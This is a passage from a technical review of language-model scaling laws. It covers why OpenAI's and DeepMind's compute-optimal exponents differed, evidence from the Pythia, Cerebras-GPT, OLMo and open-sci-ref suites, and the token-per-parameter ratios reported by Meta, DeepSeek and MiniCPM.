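OpenAI left the embeddings out of its parameter counts, which is close to subtracting a fixed number from each count. Pearce and Song, of Microsoft Research and MIT, asked what exponent OpenAI would have found if DeepMind's formula were true.

They first needed to know how large the embeddings are. Developers usually make models deeper and wider together, so the parameters outside the embeddings grow roughly with the cube of the width. The embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. If M is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the total is therefore

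N = M + ωM^(1/3)

Fitting this formula to the dimensions of DeepMind's models gave ω = 47,491. With that value, embeddings make up 83 percent of the parameters in a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters, half in a model with 10 million and less than 5 percent in a model with 1 billion.

Leaving out the embeddings reduces the parameter counts of small models by a far larger factor than those of large ones, and it reduces their apparent compute by the same factor. If one compute-optimal run has ten times the parameters and ten times the text of another, it uses 100 times the compute, and the exponent relating parameters to compute is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5. If leaving out the embeddings cuts the smaller model's count to a quarter and hardly affects the larger one's, the larger run seems to have 40 times the parameters and 400 times the compute. The exponent then becomes log 40 / log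 400, or 0.62, although the models are the same.

Pearce and Song put M into DeepMind's formula and simulated the training of 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also showed that the relation between M and compute is not strictly a power law, because its slope changes with scale and falls to about 0.5 for large models. If they are right, OpenAI's exponent was reasonably accurate for small models, given its unusual way of counting parameters, but it misled developers who used it to plan large ones.

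The same approach accounts for much of a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute (C). OpenAI found that loss falls as C^(−0.057), while in DeepMind's formula the loss above E falls as C^(−0.155), or C^(−0.178) with the refitted constants. Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's simpler formula, which has no E, to their simulated losses and got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069, much closer to OpenAI's.

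The simulation extrapolates DeepMind's formula down to a model with about 0.44 million parameters in total, a hundredth of the size of the smallest model in DeepMind's list. Pearce and Song therefore also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Once they had chosen a good learning rate for each model, changing the schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.49, which is evidence against DeepMind's explanation. However, these models were tiny and processed only 16 tokens at a time.

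### Repeating OpenAI's experiment on open data

Porian and colleagues, a mostly academic team, repeated OpenAI's experiment instead. They made more than 900 training runs across 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two public text datasets: OpenWebText2, which resembles OpenAI's data, and RefinedWeb, which resembles the web pages that made up about half of DeepMind's data.

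They began by copying OpenAI's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters, and got exponents of 0.86 and 0.84. These look too high, but OpenAI's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The published 0.73 includes a correction for the large batches that OpenAI had used. Porian and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

| Step | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
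|---|---|---|
| Copy OpenAI's method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer of a model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This takes a lot of computation, while looking up an embedding takes almost none. OpenAI left both layers out of its parameter counts, perhaps because they shared the same parameters in its models. Leaving out the last layer omits 94 percent of the parameters that do most of the computing in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, and 8 percent in the largest.

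Warmup is the opening part of a training run, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. The best amount of text for small models would otherwise have been less than that or only slightly more, so they needed extra text to get through the warmup. This raised the best amount of text at small compute budgets, so it grew only slowly as compute increased, and the best model size seemed to grow fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by warming up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

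Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind suspected was the main cause of the discrepancy, had little effect on the exponent. OpenAI's schedule lowered the rate over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at this scale never used more than 10 billion, so the rate had hardly begun to fall. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. In the last step, Porian and colleagues used no decay at all and still got an exponent of about 0.5. Decay did lower the loss considerably, so it is still worth using.

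Tuning the optimizer closed the rest of the gap. OpenAI had used batches of about 524,000 tokens for most of its runs, and at that batch size a small compute-optimal model trains for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues tested many combinations of batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting on small models, and extrapolated the best values to larger ones. When they extended the resulting law to Chinchilla's compute budget, it predicted a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's. The losses of the tuned runs also followed a smooth curve that predicted the losses of larger runs well, while losses from their experiments before tuning extrapolated poorly.

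The close match warrants caution for two reasons. First, Porian and colleagues tuned their settings for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which could favor DeepMind's ratio. They checked this and found that perfect tuning would probably change little. Second, they knew what answer to expect, which can lead researchers to stop looking for errors once they reach it. It helps that they tuned only on RefinedWeb and that the same settings also gave about 0.5 on OpenWebText2.

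### Where the two explanations differ

Pearce and Song, like Porian and colleagues, accept DeepMind's exponent but reject its explanation for why OpenAI's was different. The two teams disagree about how much of the difference comes from how parameters are counted. Pearce and Song call this the primary cause, and their calculation reaches OpenAI's exponent without any other cause. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer accounts for less than half of the total drop in the exponent on either dataset.

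Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the teams were explaining different numbers. Porian and colleagues started from OpenAI's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, and Pearce and Song from the corrected 0.73. OpenAI's correction had already dealt with most of the batch-size problem. Porian and colleagues showed this by keeping their tuned settings and restoring the other two errors, which gave an exponent of 0.717.

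Each error's apparent share also depends on the order in which the errors are corrected. In the example with two runs, the miscount raises a true exponent of 0.5 by 0.12, but it would raise an exponent of 0.7 by only 0.07. Porian and colleagues corrected the count first, while the other errors still raised the exponent. If they had corrected it last, its share would probably have looked larger.

Shortening the warmup lowered the exponent by 0.10 in the experiments, and a calculation that starts from DeepMind's formula cannot account for this effect. Pearce and Song describe the other team's findings as complementary to their own, but expect factors such as warmup to have a smaller effect. The experiments are better evidence on warmup because they varied it directly and used about a thousand times as much compute as the tiny models did. OpenAI's plot also shows that the best number of steps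 was close to or below 3,000 for many budgets. OpenAI's 0.73 therefore probably reflects both the counting and the warmup.

### What it took to correct the error

DeepMind, another closed lab, discovered that OpenAI's scaling advice was wrong, rather than outside researchers. The discovery came two years after the advice, when developers had already built several very large models with too little text. DeepMind had the compute to train a rival to Gopher and a commercial reason to want a better model for the same money. Its correction was right, but its explanation of OpenAI's error was mostly wrong, and one of its three calculations contained a mistake. Open research later corrected both the explanation and the calculation.

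All the experiments by Porian and colleagues took 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about half a percent of the compute DeepMind used to train the Chinchilla model alone. A university team could probably have found the warmup problem soon after 2020, since the evidence for it was in OpenAI's paper. But a small team could not have proved that OpenAI's law failed at large scale, because it would have had no large model to test.

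The checks also depended on details that the companies had published. OpenAI described its warmup, its batch size and its way of counting parameters. DeepMind published a plot with a dot for each run, a list of model dimensions and, apparently by accident, its unrounded constants. One of the Chinchilla paper's authors also answered questions about the code. OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 contains almost none of this detail, so outsiders would find it much harder to spot a similar mistake in its forecast.

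Independent support for Chinchilla's equal division of compute between model size and training data is strongest at small scale. The new runs by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song count as separate evidence because they used different text and code, whereas the two re-analyses relied on DeepMind's own runs. The largest of the new runs took 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about one seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's budget. At Chinchilla's scale, the evidence for equal division still comes mainly from companies' reports about their own models.

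## The open model suites: Pythia, Cerebras-GPT and OLMo

An open model suite is a family of models of several sizes that one team trains in a uniform way and releases for anyone to compare. These suites include much larger training runs than the academic experiments that supported DeepMind's advice. The largest models in Pythia and Cerebras-GPT each took roughly 300 times as much compute as the largest of those academic runs. But no team can hold everything fixed as its models grow, and what it chooses to hold fixed determines which scaling claims its suite can test.

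### Pythia: the same text for every size

EleutherAI built Pythia mainly to study how models learn, rather than to test scaling laws. Biderman and colleagues wanted differences between the models to come from size alone, so they put uniformity ahead of performance. All the models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, in batches of 2.1 million, and used an arrangement of layers that engineers generally advise against below 6 billion parameters. The learning rate was an exception, falling from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. To the team's surprise, the models still did about as well on benchmarks as models of the same size from Meta's OPT suite.

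In one case study, the team tested whether models do better on tasks whose terms appear often in the training text. A correlation appeared after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but was largely absent from smaller models. Because the suite is uniform, with every model trained on the same text in the same order, differences in the data could not explain this gap.

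Because the amount of training text, D, is the same for every Pythia model, the term B/D^β in the scaling law L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β is constant, and only the model-size term, A/N^α, varies. Comparing the models therefore shows how loss changes with model size. On a held-out part of the Pile, the loss falls from 2.504 at 70 million parameters to 1.582 at 12 billion. But this comparison can't separate the irreducible loss, E, from the loss due to limited text, B/D^β, because both are the same for every model.

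The second set of Pythia models shows that a loss difference of about 1 percent can reflect how closely the test text resembles the training text. EleutherAI trained this set on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents, which left 207 billion tokens, so training made about one and a half passes through the text. Dey and colleagues measured a loss of 1.601 for the set's 12-billion-parameter model, worse than the 1.582 of its counterpart. They had expected the higher loss, since the other models might have seen duplicated data in training. The model's average benchmark score was slightly better than its counterpart's, at 0.564 against 0.562.

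### Cerebras-GPT: more text for larger models

Cerebras built its suite to trace the lowest loss available at each level of compute. The seven models range from 111 million parameters with 2.2 billion tokens to 13 billion parameters with 257 billion tokens, always at about 20 tokens per parameter. The compute increases almost 9,000-fold from the smallest to the largest. Dey and colleagues released the models and the code, and fitted this law to the losses:

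L(f) = (f / (5.984 × 10²²))^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

Here f is the training compute in FLOPs. When f equals 5.984 × 10²², the first term is 1 and the predicted loss is 1.5066. The 13-billion-parameter model took 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, or 0.384 times that amount. Raising 0.384 to the power −0.0737 gives 1.073, and adding 0.5066 gives about 1.58. The measured loss was 1.572. The same calculation for the whole suite gives:

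| Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss from the law | Measured loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.60 | 2.608 | +0.2% |
| 256 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.37 | 2.349 | −0.8% |
| 590 million | 6.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.17 | 2.181 | +0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.99 | 1.997 | +0.3% |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1.85 | 1.834 | −0.8% |
| 6.7 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1.69 | 1.704 | +1.0% |
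| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.58 | 1.572 | −0.5% |

These differences show how well the curve describes the models, but not whether it can forecast, since it was meant to describe the whole suite. Dey and colleagues report a separate forecast from a similar law fitted to the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model's loss came within 0.5 percent of the projection, which is a good result because loss fell by almost 8 percent between the two sizes. But the larger model took only 3.7 times the compute of the smaller one, and the forecast and the result appeared in the same paper, so readers cannot confirm that the forecast came first.

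Anyone can repeat the exercise with the published figures. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of compute and loss for the six smaller models predicts a loss of 1.570 for the largest, almost exactly the measured value. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the six models typically lie about 0.8 percent from the line.

A straight line of this kind has no irreducible loss, yet it fits all seven models nearly as well as the published law, with a typical error of 0.75 percent compared with 0.66 percent. The suite therefore gives little information about the level at which loss stops falling. The choice between the two fits hardly matters within the measured range, but it matters a lot when they are extrapolated. At the compute budget of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, the published law gives a loss of 1.13 and the straight line gives 1.05.

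Much of the scatter around the curve probably comes from training settings. Dey and colleagues used different learning rates, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules for different model sizes, and increased the largest model's batch size partway through training. They then trained five more models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, using maximal update parameterization, which adjusts a model's starting values and learning rates to its width so that settings tuned on a small model also suit larger ones. They tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used the same base learning rate for all five. The scatter fell from 0.66 percent to 0.04 percent, and the loss was 0.43 percent lower on average.

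The five models probably lined up this well partly by chance, because their scatter of 0.04 percent is about a ninth of the variation that the team attributes to random starting values and data order alone. Porian and colleagues also found that well-tuned runs extrapolate better, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

### How Pythia approaches the Cerebras curve

Dey and colleagues measured both suites on the same test text and corrected for their different vocabularies, so readers can compare each Pythia model with the Cerebras scaling law at the same compute. For example, Pythia's 410-million-parameter model and Cerebras's 2.7-billion-parameter model both took about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train. The Pythia model, which had far fewer parameters and trained on far more text, reached a loss of 1.971, while the Cerebras model reached 1.834.

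The gap narrows steadily as Pythia's models grow, because the same 300 billion tokens are then shared among more parameters:

| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Loss from the Cerebras law | Gap | Gap expected from DeepMind's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4,300 | 2.504 | 2.05 | 22% | 17% |
| 410 million | 730 | 1.971 | 1.85 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 billion | 300 | 1.845 | 1.78 | 3.5% | 4.2% |
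| 2.8 billion | 107 | 1.720 | 1.69 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 43 | 1.626 | 1.62 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 12 billion | 25 | 1.582 | 1.58 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The gap of 0.3 percent at 12 billion parameters is the figure that Dey and colleagues report. The other gaps follow from their law and their published losses. To get a formula for the last column, the team read points off DeepMind's plots at three levels of compute, fitted a curve, and checked it against a fourth level:

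proportional increase in loss = 0.023 × [ln √(20/τ)]²

where τ is the number of tokens per parameter. The formula gives zero at 20 tokens per parameter and rises slowly at first. It depends only on the ratio, whatever the model's size. The close match from 410 million parameters up is good evidence that the cost of a poor split is similar on DeepMind's text and on the Pile.

The smallest Pythia model used 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a loss that the Cerebras law predicts for about 5 × 10¹⁸, so a better split between parameters and training tokens would have saved about 97 percent of the compute. At 12 billion parameters, the saving would have been only about 6 percent. If the pattern holds, a Pythia model with 15 billion parameters would have 20 tokens per parameter and lie on the Cerebras curve, and larger models would move away from it again because they would have too little text.

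The two suites also differ in architecture, which could explain part of the gap. Pythia's arrangement of layers supposedly harms small models, and the gap is largest for small models. But Pythia's small models performed about as well as OPT's, and an architectural weakness would be unlikely to produce gaps so close to those expected from DeepMind's data.

Dey and colleagues also varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters for the models in their own suite with 111, 256 and 590 million parameters. The lowest losses came between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter, but loss barely changed between 20 and 40, and most of the differences were no larger than chance variation. This is much stronger evidence against a ratio in the hundreds than against a ratio of 40. Neither suite includes a large model trained on far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, so neither tests the error that OpenAI's 2020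 advice led to.

### Variation between random seeds

A team that trains only one model of each size cannot tell whether a departure from a scaling law is real or due to chance. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of chance by repeating Pythia's training with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed determines a model's starting values and how the training text is divided into batches. Including the originals, there are 50 runs and about 7,000 saved states.

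Training was largely stable, and larger models did better with every seed, except on tests where every model scored at chance level. Only two runs had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models that had loss spikes, or sudden jumps in loss, during training. Statistics on their internal values differed from those of the other runs long before the two models' scores fell. However, the team needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

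Two of the ten runs at the largest size went badly, compared with none of the forty at smaller sizes. Larger models might be less stable, but there are too few runs to tell. Pythia's five larger sizes have only one run each per dataset. For the models trained on the deduplicated dataset, Dey and colleagues list a loss of 1.889 at 1.4 billion parameters and 1.858 at 1 billion, which looks odd because the larger model has the higher loss. That could be a bad run, but it may well be a misprint, since the larger model did better on six of seven benchmarks.

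The seeds mattered more for individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of models that differed only in their seed, and agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. Two runs can therefore reach nearly the same score while getting different questions right, so a law that predicts the average score is much less useful for predicting any single answer.

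In the repeated runs, benchmark accuracy also fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million parameters, most of all in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link this drop to earlier research on saturation, in which a small model's internal representation has too few dimensions for its large vocabulary. Saturation might also explain why Pythia's 70-million-parameter model lies further from the Cerebras curve than expected from DeepMind's data.

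### OLMo: full records, few sizes

The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory that wanted to give researchers a competitive, fully open model. The first paper, *OLMo*, describes models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on at least 2 trillion tokens. Ai2 released the data, the code, hundreds of checkpoints and the training logs, so outsiders can follow the loss through the whole run. It also trained the larger model separately on AMD and Nvidia clusters and got nearly identical benchmark results by 2 trillion tokens.

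Later OLMo releases include larger models but still have few sizes. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists four for OLMo 2: 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, the largest was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, or about 190 tokens per parameter and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. A line fits any two points perfectly, so two sizes cannot show whether loss follows a power law.

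Olmo 3 offers an unusually complete record. Ai2 promises "full traceability back to training data" in its *Olmo 3* announcement, and Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, points out that others could retrain the models completely from the released materials. Google engineers have since done this for the smaller model, with Ai2's participation. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) used Google's chips and training software in place of Ai2's GPUs and PyTorch code, and matched the original on held-out measurements. Google had a commercial reason to show that its chips could train the model. The match makes a software or hardware fault in the original run unlikely, but it doesn't test the training text or recipe, which both runs shared.

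Full records also let researchers change one part of a recipe at a large scale. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter model. Attention layers access earlier tokens directly, while the replacements compress them into a fixed-size memory. Trained with nearly the same settings, the new model reached the same loss on web text with 35 percent fewer tokens, and therefore about 35 percent less compute.

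One change of architecture made training about 1.5 times as efficient, so a similar undisclosed change could by itself put a closed lab's losses well below an open scaling curve. After pretraining, the hybrid model was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code and general question answering. After a further stage of training on selected text, it led in all four areas.

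Ai2's latest release has more sizes, but the models are small. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five hybrid models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters as a successor to Pythia, with 1,707 saved states. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, so a university team could repeat it. Unlike in Pythia, the larger models are trained on more text, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest to 5.07 trillion for the largest. That is about 1,500 and 1,900 tokens per parameter, close to a hundred times the Cerebras ratio. Researchers can use Olmicro to study how performance grows when size and text increase together, and Ai2 has used the four smaller models to forecast the largest one's benchmark score. But as with Pythia, they can't use it to find the compute-optimal split between size and text.

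### open-sci-ref: the same models on different text

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT were trained on the same text collection, so neither can be used to measure how much their results depend on it. For *open-sci-ref 0.01*, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025), from the open research group LAION and its partners, deliberately varied the text. They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on eight public datasets, and released the saved model states, logs and code. Each run used 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens, and the training was done on publicly funded European supercomputers.

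The leading datasets kept their order as the models grew. Nemotron-CC-HQ, which mixes web pages with synthetic text, was the best, followed by DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The Pile, another of the eight datasets, ranked below the top three. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 0.66 across 11 benchmarks with Nemotron-CC-HQ, 0.57 with DCLM and 0.56 with FineWeb-Edu, although each run used the same 1.02 × 10²² FLOPs.

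Most of that lead comes from two benchmarks, MMLU and a test of common sense, on which the models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu did no better than guessing. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to the synthetic text in Nemotron-CC-HQ, which includes material resembling instructions and helps a model handle multiple-choice questions. Without those two tests, the averages are 0.68, 0.65 and 0.64. The choice of training text still matters, but much of the apparent difference in ability may come from familiarity with a question format.

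The release also fixes a weakness of Pythia's saved states. Nezhurina and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for most of each run and lowered it only in the last fifth. A researcher can take a saved state from the constant part, lower the learning rate from there, and get a properly finished shorter run. This takes much less compute than training from the beginning, and it lets researchers study each model size at several amounts of training text. However, the team tuned its settings at 1.3 billion parameters and used them for every size, and Porian and colleagues found that this can distort a fitted law.

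Nezhurina and colleagues do not call their own trend lines scaling laws. They warn that inefficient small models can make a training method seem to improve very quickly with compute. Pythia is a clear example. A power law through its smallest and largest models has an exponent of 0.092, while the straight-line fit to Cerebras-GPT has an exponent of 0.055. The Pythia line is steep only because its smallest models used compute very badly, so there is no reason to expect Pythia to overtake Cerebras-GPT just beyond 12 billion parameters, as the two lines imply.

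### Modest compute and borrowed advice

The suites with consistent recipes across many sizes are far below frontier scale, and the largest fully open models have few sizes to compare:

| Suite | Number of sizes | Compute of the largest run (FLOPs) | How many times more compute Llama 3 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-sci-ref | 4 | 1.0 × 10²² | 3,700 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 7 | 2.3 × 10²² | 1,700 |
| Pythia | 8 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1,600 |
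| Olmicro | 5 | about 8.5 × 10²² | 450 |
| OLMo 2 | 4 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 33 |

Pythia and Cerebras-GPT are also dated. Both use a text collection from 2020 and architectures close to GPT-3's. Ai2 notes that even the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, so the suite cannot show how scores on such a test grow with scale. The losses are more useful because they fall measurably with each step up in scale, but they describe an older kind of model and text.

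Dey and colleagues followed DeepMind's advice and trained the main Cerebras-GPT suite at 20 tokens per parameter, so its smooth curve does not show that this ratio is best. Newer data would not remove this limitation. A suite trained at 40 tokens per parameter would probably have produced an equally smooth curve. By the team's formula, its losses would have been only about 0.3 percent higher, which is less than the typical difference between two runs with different random seeds.

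## Why published scaling laws agree in shape and differ in numbers

Published scaling laws for text models nearly all have the same form, in which loss falls toward a floor as a power of model size, training text or compute. The exponents set how fast loss falls and how a developer should divide a growing budget. Exponents for the best model size mostly lie near 0.5, but the recommended amount of training text ranges from about 20 tokens per parameter to almost 200.

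Scaling studies agree most easily on form because most teams fit a power law and few test another curve against it. Czech and colleagues list several rival formulas but assume DeepMind's is correct throughout their analysis. Different smooth curves can fit about equally well over the range a typical study covers. For example, a power law fits the Cerebras-GPT losses about equally well with or without an irreducible loss term. The agreement is therefore good evidence that loss keeps falling smoothly across the measured range, but weaker evidence for any particular equation.

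Some of the numbers differ only because the studies use different units. The loss axis in Meta's scaling plot runs from 0.70 to 0.95, well below the 1.69 that DeepMind gives as the irreducible loss, because the companies measured loss on different text and in different ways. Token size also varies. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, a Llama 3 token holds 3.94 characters of English on average, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2, so 40 tokens per parameter in Llama 3's units would be about 50 in Llama 2's. Changing the size of a token multiplies a constant in the law but doesn't change the exponents, so exponents are easier to compare than tokens-per-parameter ratios.

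### Llama 3's compute-allocation law

Meta ran IsoFLOP experiments at ten compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. It located the best amount of text at each budget with a parabola and fitted this power law to the results:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Here D is the optimal number of training tokens for a compute budget of C FLOPs. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, Meta reports that the law gives an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give about 563 billion parameters and 11.3 trillion tokens for the same budget.

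For the same budget, the printed formula gives about 10.5 trillion tokens, 37 percent less than Meta recommends. Ordinary rounding cannot explain the gap, because even the largest constants that round to the printed 0.53 and 0.29 give only about 14.3 trillion.

The missing digits are in the legend of one of Meta's plots, which lists the exponent as 0.537 and the constant as 0.299. These values give 16.3 trillion tokens, or between 15.8 and 16.8 trillion after allowing for rounding, which includes Meta's figure. Meta apparently cut off the third digit in the main text instead of rounding. Czech and colleagues confirmed the exponent by reading the individual runs off another of Meta's plots and refitting them, which gave 0.5368.

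At Meta's budget, adding 0.001 to the exponent raises the recommended amount of text by 6 percent. Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar problem in DeepMind's printed formula, where a small change in an exponent also has a large effect. Without the legend, outsiders could not have told whether Meta had made a mistake or had just shortened its numbers. By the 6ND rule, training the recommended model on the recommended amount of text would still take 3.99 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, 5 percent over the budget, perhaps because Meta counted compute slightly differently.

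With the full digits, Meta's law turns out to agree with DeepMind's advice in the range where Meta had data:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Best tokens per parameter by Meta's law |
|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁸ (smallest experiment) | 13 |
| 1.7 × 10²¹ | 20 |
| 10²² (largest experiment) | 23 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (largest Llama 3 model) | 42 |

The two companies' advice differs by a factor of two only after Meta extrapolates its law to 3,800 times the compute of its largest experiment. Over that range, the gap between exponents of 0.537 and 0.5 accounts for most of the difference.

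The gap may come from the parabola fits. When Czech and colleagues instead fitted the full loss formula to Meta's runs, the best amount of text at the final budget was roughly 10 trillion tokens, or about 16 per parameter. The ratio of β to α in their fit implies an exponent for text of about 0.51. Meta's runs can therefore support either 16 or 42 tokens per parameter, depending on the method of analysis.

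### DeepSeek's three corpora and MiniCPM's ratio

DeepSeek concluded in its 2024 analysis that the best split of compute between model size and training data depends on the quality of the training text. Czech and colleagues' table of published exponents lists DeepSeek's results for the best model size as 0.450 on an early version of its own corpus, 0.524 on the current version and 0.578 on OpenWebText2, a public corpus. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be 22, 37 or 54 times as large.

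If DeepSeek is right, no single exponent works for every developer, and a company that improves its data should also reconsider the size of its models. But DeepSeek's numbers are not directly comparable with those of other companies. Li and colleagues explain that DeepSeek introduced a measure of computation per token that excludes embeddings, because the usual 6ND approximation can fail for models that process long passages. A different way of counting can change the exponent, as the dispute between OpenAI and DeepMind showed.

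An even larger disagreement comes from MiniCPM, a family of small language models that Hu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and their partners described in 2024. Thompson's list of scaling laws (2023, since updated) gives the Tsinghua ratio as 192 tokens per parameter, almost ten times DeepMind's. Li and colleagues still count both studies among those that found that OpenAI's 2020 law underestimates the need for data.

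Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. According to the formula Cerebras fitted to points from DeepMind's plots, training at 192 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would raise the loss by about 3 percent, several times the variation between runs with different random seeds. Either the best ratio was much higher for MiniCPM's data and training method, or the MiniCPM analysis contained a consistent error. The learning-rate schedule is one possible cause of the gap. The MiniCPM team kept the rate constant for most of training and lowered it at the end, and Li and colleagues cite the team's paper among those showing that changing the schedule can greatly affect a scaling study's results.

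### Flat minima

Large disagreements about the best split can have little effect on loss, because the curve of loss against model size is nearly flat around its lowest point. Suppose the compute is fixed and a developer makes the model slightly larger than the best size. The loss from limited model size falls, but the model gets less text, so the loss from limited text rises. At the best split these two effects cancel exactly. Close to it, they almost cancel, and DeepMind's formula leaves only a small remainder:

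extra loss ≈ ½ αβR(ln k)²

Here k is the model's size divided by the best size, R is the loss above the irreducible loss at the best split, and α and β are the exponents in DeepMind's formula. With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, using a model half the best size adds only about 3 percent to R. That model also trains on twice as much text, which gives it four times as many tokens per parameter, so a fourfold disagreement about the best ratio is only a twofold disagreement about the best size.

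The formula also explains why Meta's curves became flatter as compute grew. R shrinks as models improve, while the irreducible loss stays the same. At 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, R is about 28 percent of the total loss, and halving the model's size raises the total by 0.9 percent. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, R is only 4 percent of the total, and halving the model's size raises the total by 0.12 percent.

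This makes a bad split look cheaper than it is. Loss falls so slowly with compute at large scale that even a tiny reduction takes a lot of computation. Halving the model's size wastes about 16 percent of the compute at either budget, in the sense that a run with the best split could reach the same loss with 16 percent less. The same refit gives these costs for several ways of spending 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs:

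| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Extra loss | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best split by the refit | 619 billion | 10.2 trillion | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepMind's usual ratio | 563 billion | 11.3 trillion | 20 | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 as trained | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 0.04% | 6% |
| MiniCPM's ratio | 182 billion | 34.9 trillion | 192 | 0.4% | 40% |

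The 6 percent estimate for Llama 3, which uses DeepMind's data, is close to the 6.5 percent that Czech and colleagues calculated from Meta's data, so the disagreement between Meta and DeepMind is minor by either measure. A developer whose models behaved like DeepMind's would waste a lot of compute by using MiniCPM's ratio of 192, even though the loss would be only slightly higher. The ratio would waste no compute if it were the best one for that developer's recipe.

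Flat curves also help cause the disagreements, because the lowest point of a shallow curve is hard to find. Based on six real IsoFLOP experiments, Czech and colleagues simulated random errors in the loss with a standard deviation of between 0.01 and 0.05. At 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, halving the model's size changes the loss by about 0.02. Because this change is similar in size to the errors, a researcher needs many runs to locate the lowest point.

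Small errors in locating the minimum can noticeably change the exponent. If a team's experiments span a hundredfold range of compute, and its estimate of the best model size is 10 percent too low at the smallest compute budget and 10 percent too high at the largest, the exponent will be about 0.04 too high.

The choice of model sizes to test creates another error, which more runs of the same kind do not remove. Researchers must guess where the minimum lies before they start. If the guesses are off by the same factor at every budget, all the estimated minima shift together, so the recommended size is wrong but the exponent is right. If the guesses get worse as compute grows, the exponent is wrong too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this drift in plots published by DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek but could not measure its effect there.

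### Recipes or noise

The differences between published exponents have two possible explanations. Each exponent may be a property of the recipe that produced it, in which case a developer has to measure its own. Or the studies may all be estimating one constant, with errors. The following exponents come from ordinary transformers, the standard architecture for language models, trained on text:

| Study | Training text | Exponent for the best model size |
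|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Own corpus, early version | 0.450 |
| Merrill and colleagues (Ai2) | Web text | 0.458 |
| Meta | Llama 3 corpus | 0.463 |
| DeepMind | MassiveText | 0.49 |
| Porian and colleagues | RefinedWeb | 0.497 |
| Porian and colleagues | OpenWebText2 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek | Own corpus, current version | 0.524 |
| DeepSeek | OpenWebText2 | 0.578 |

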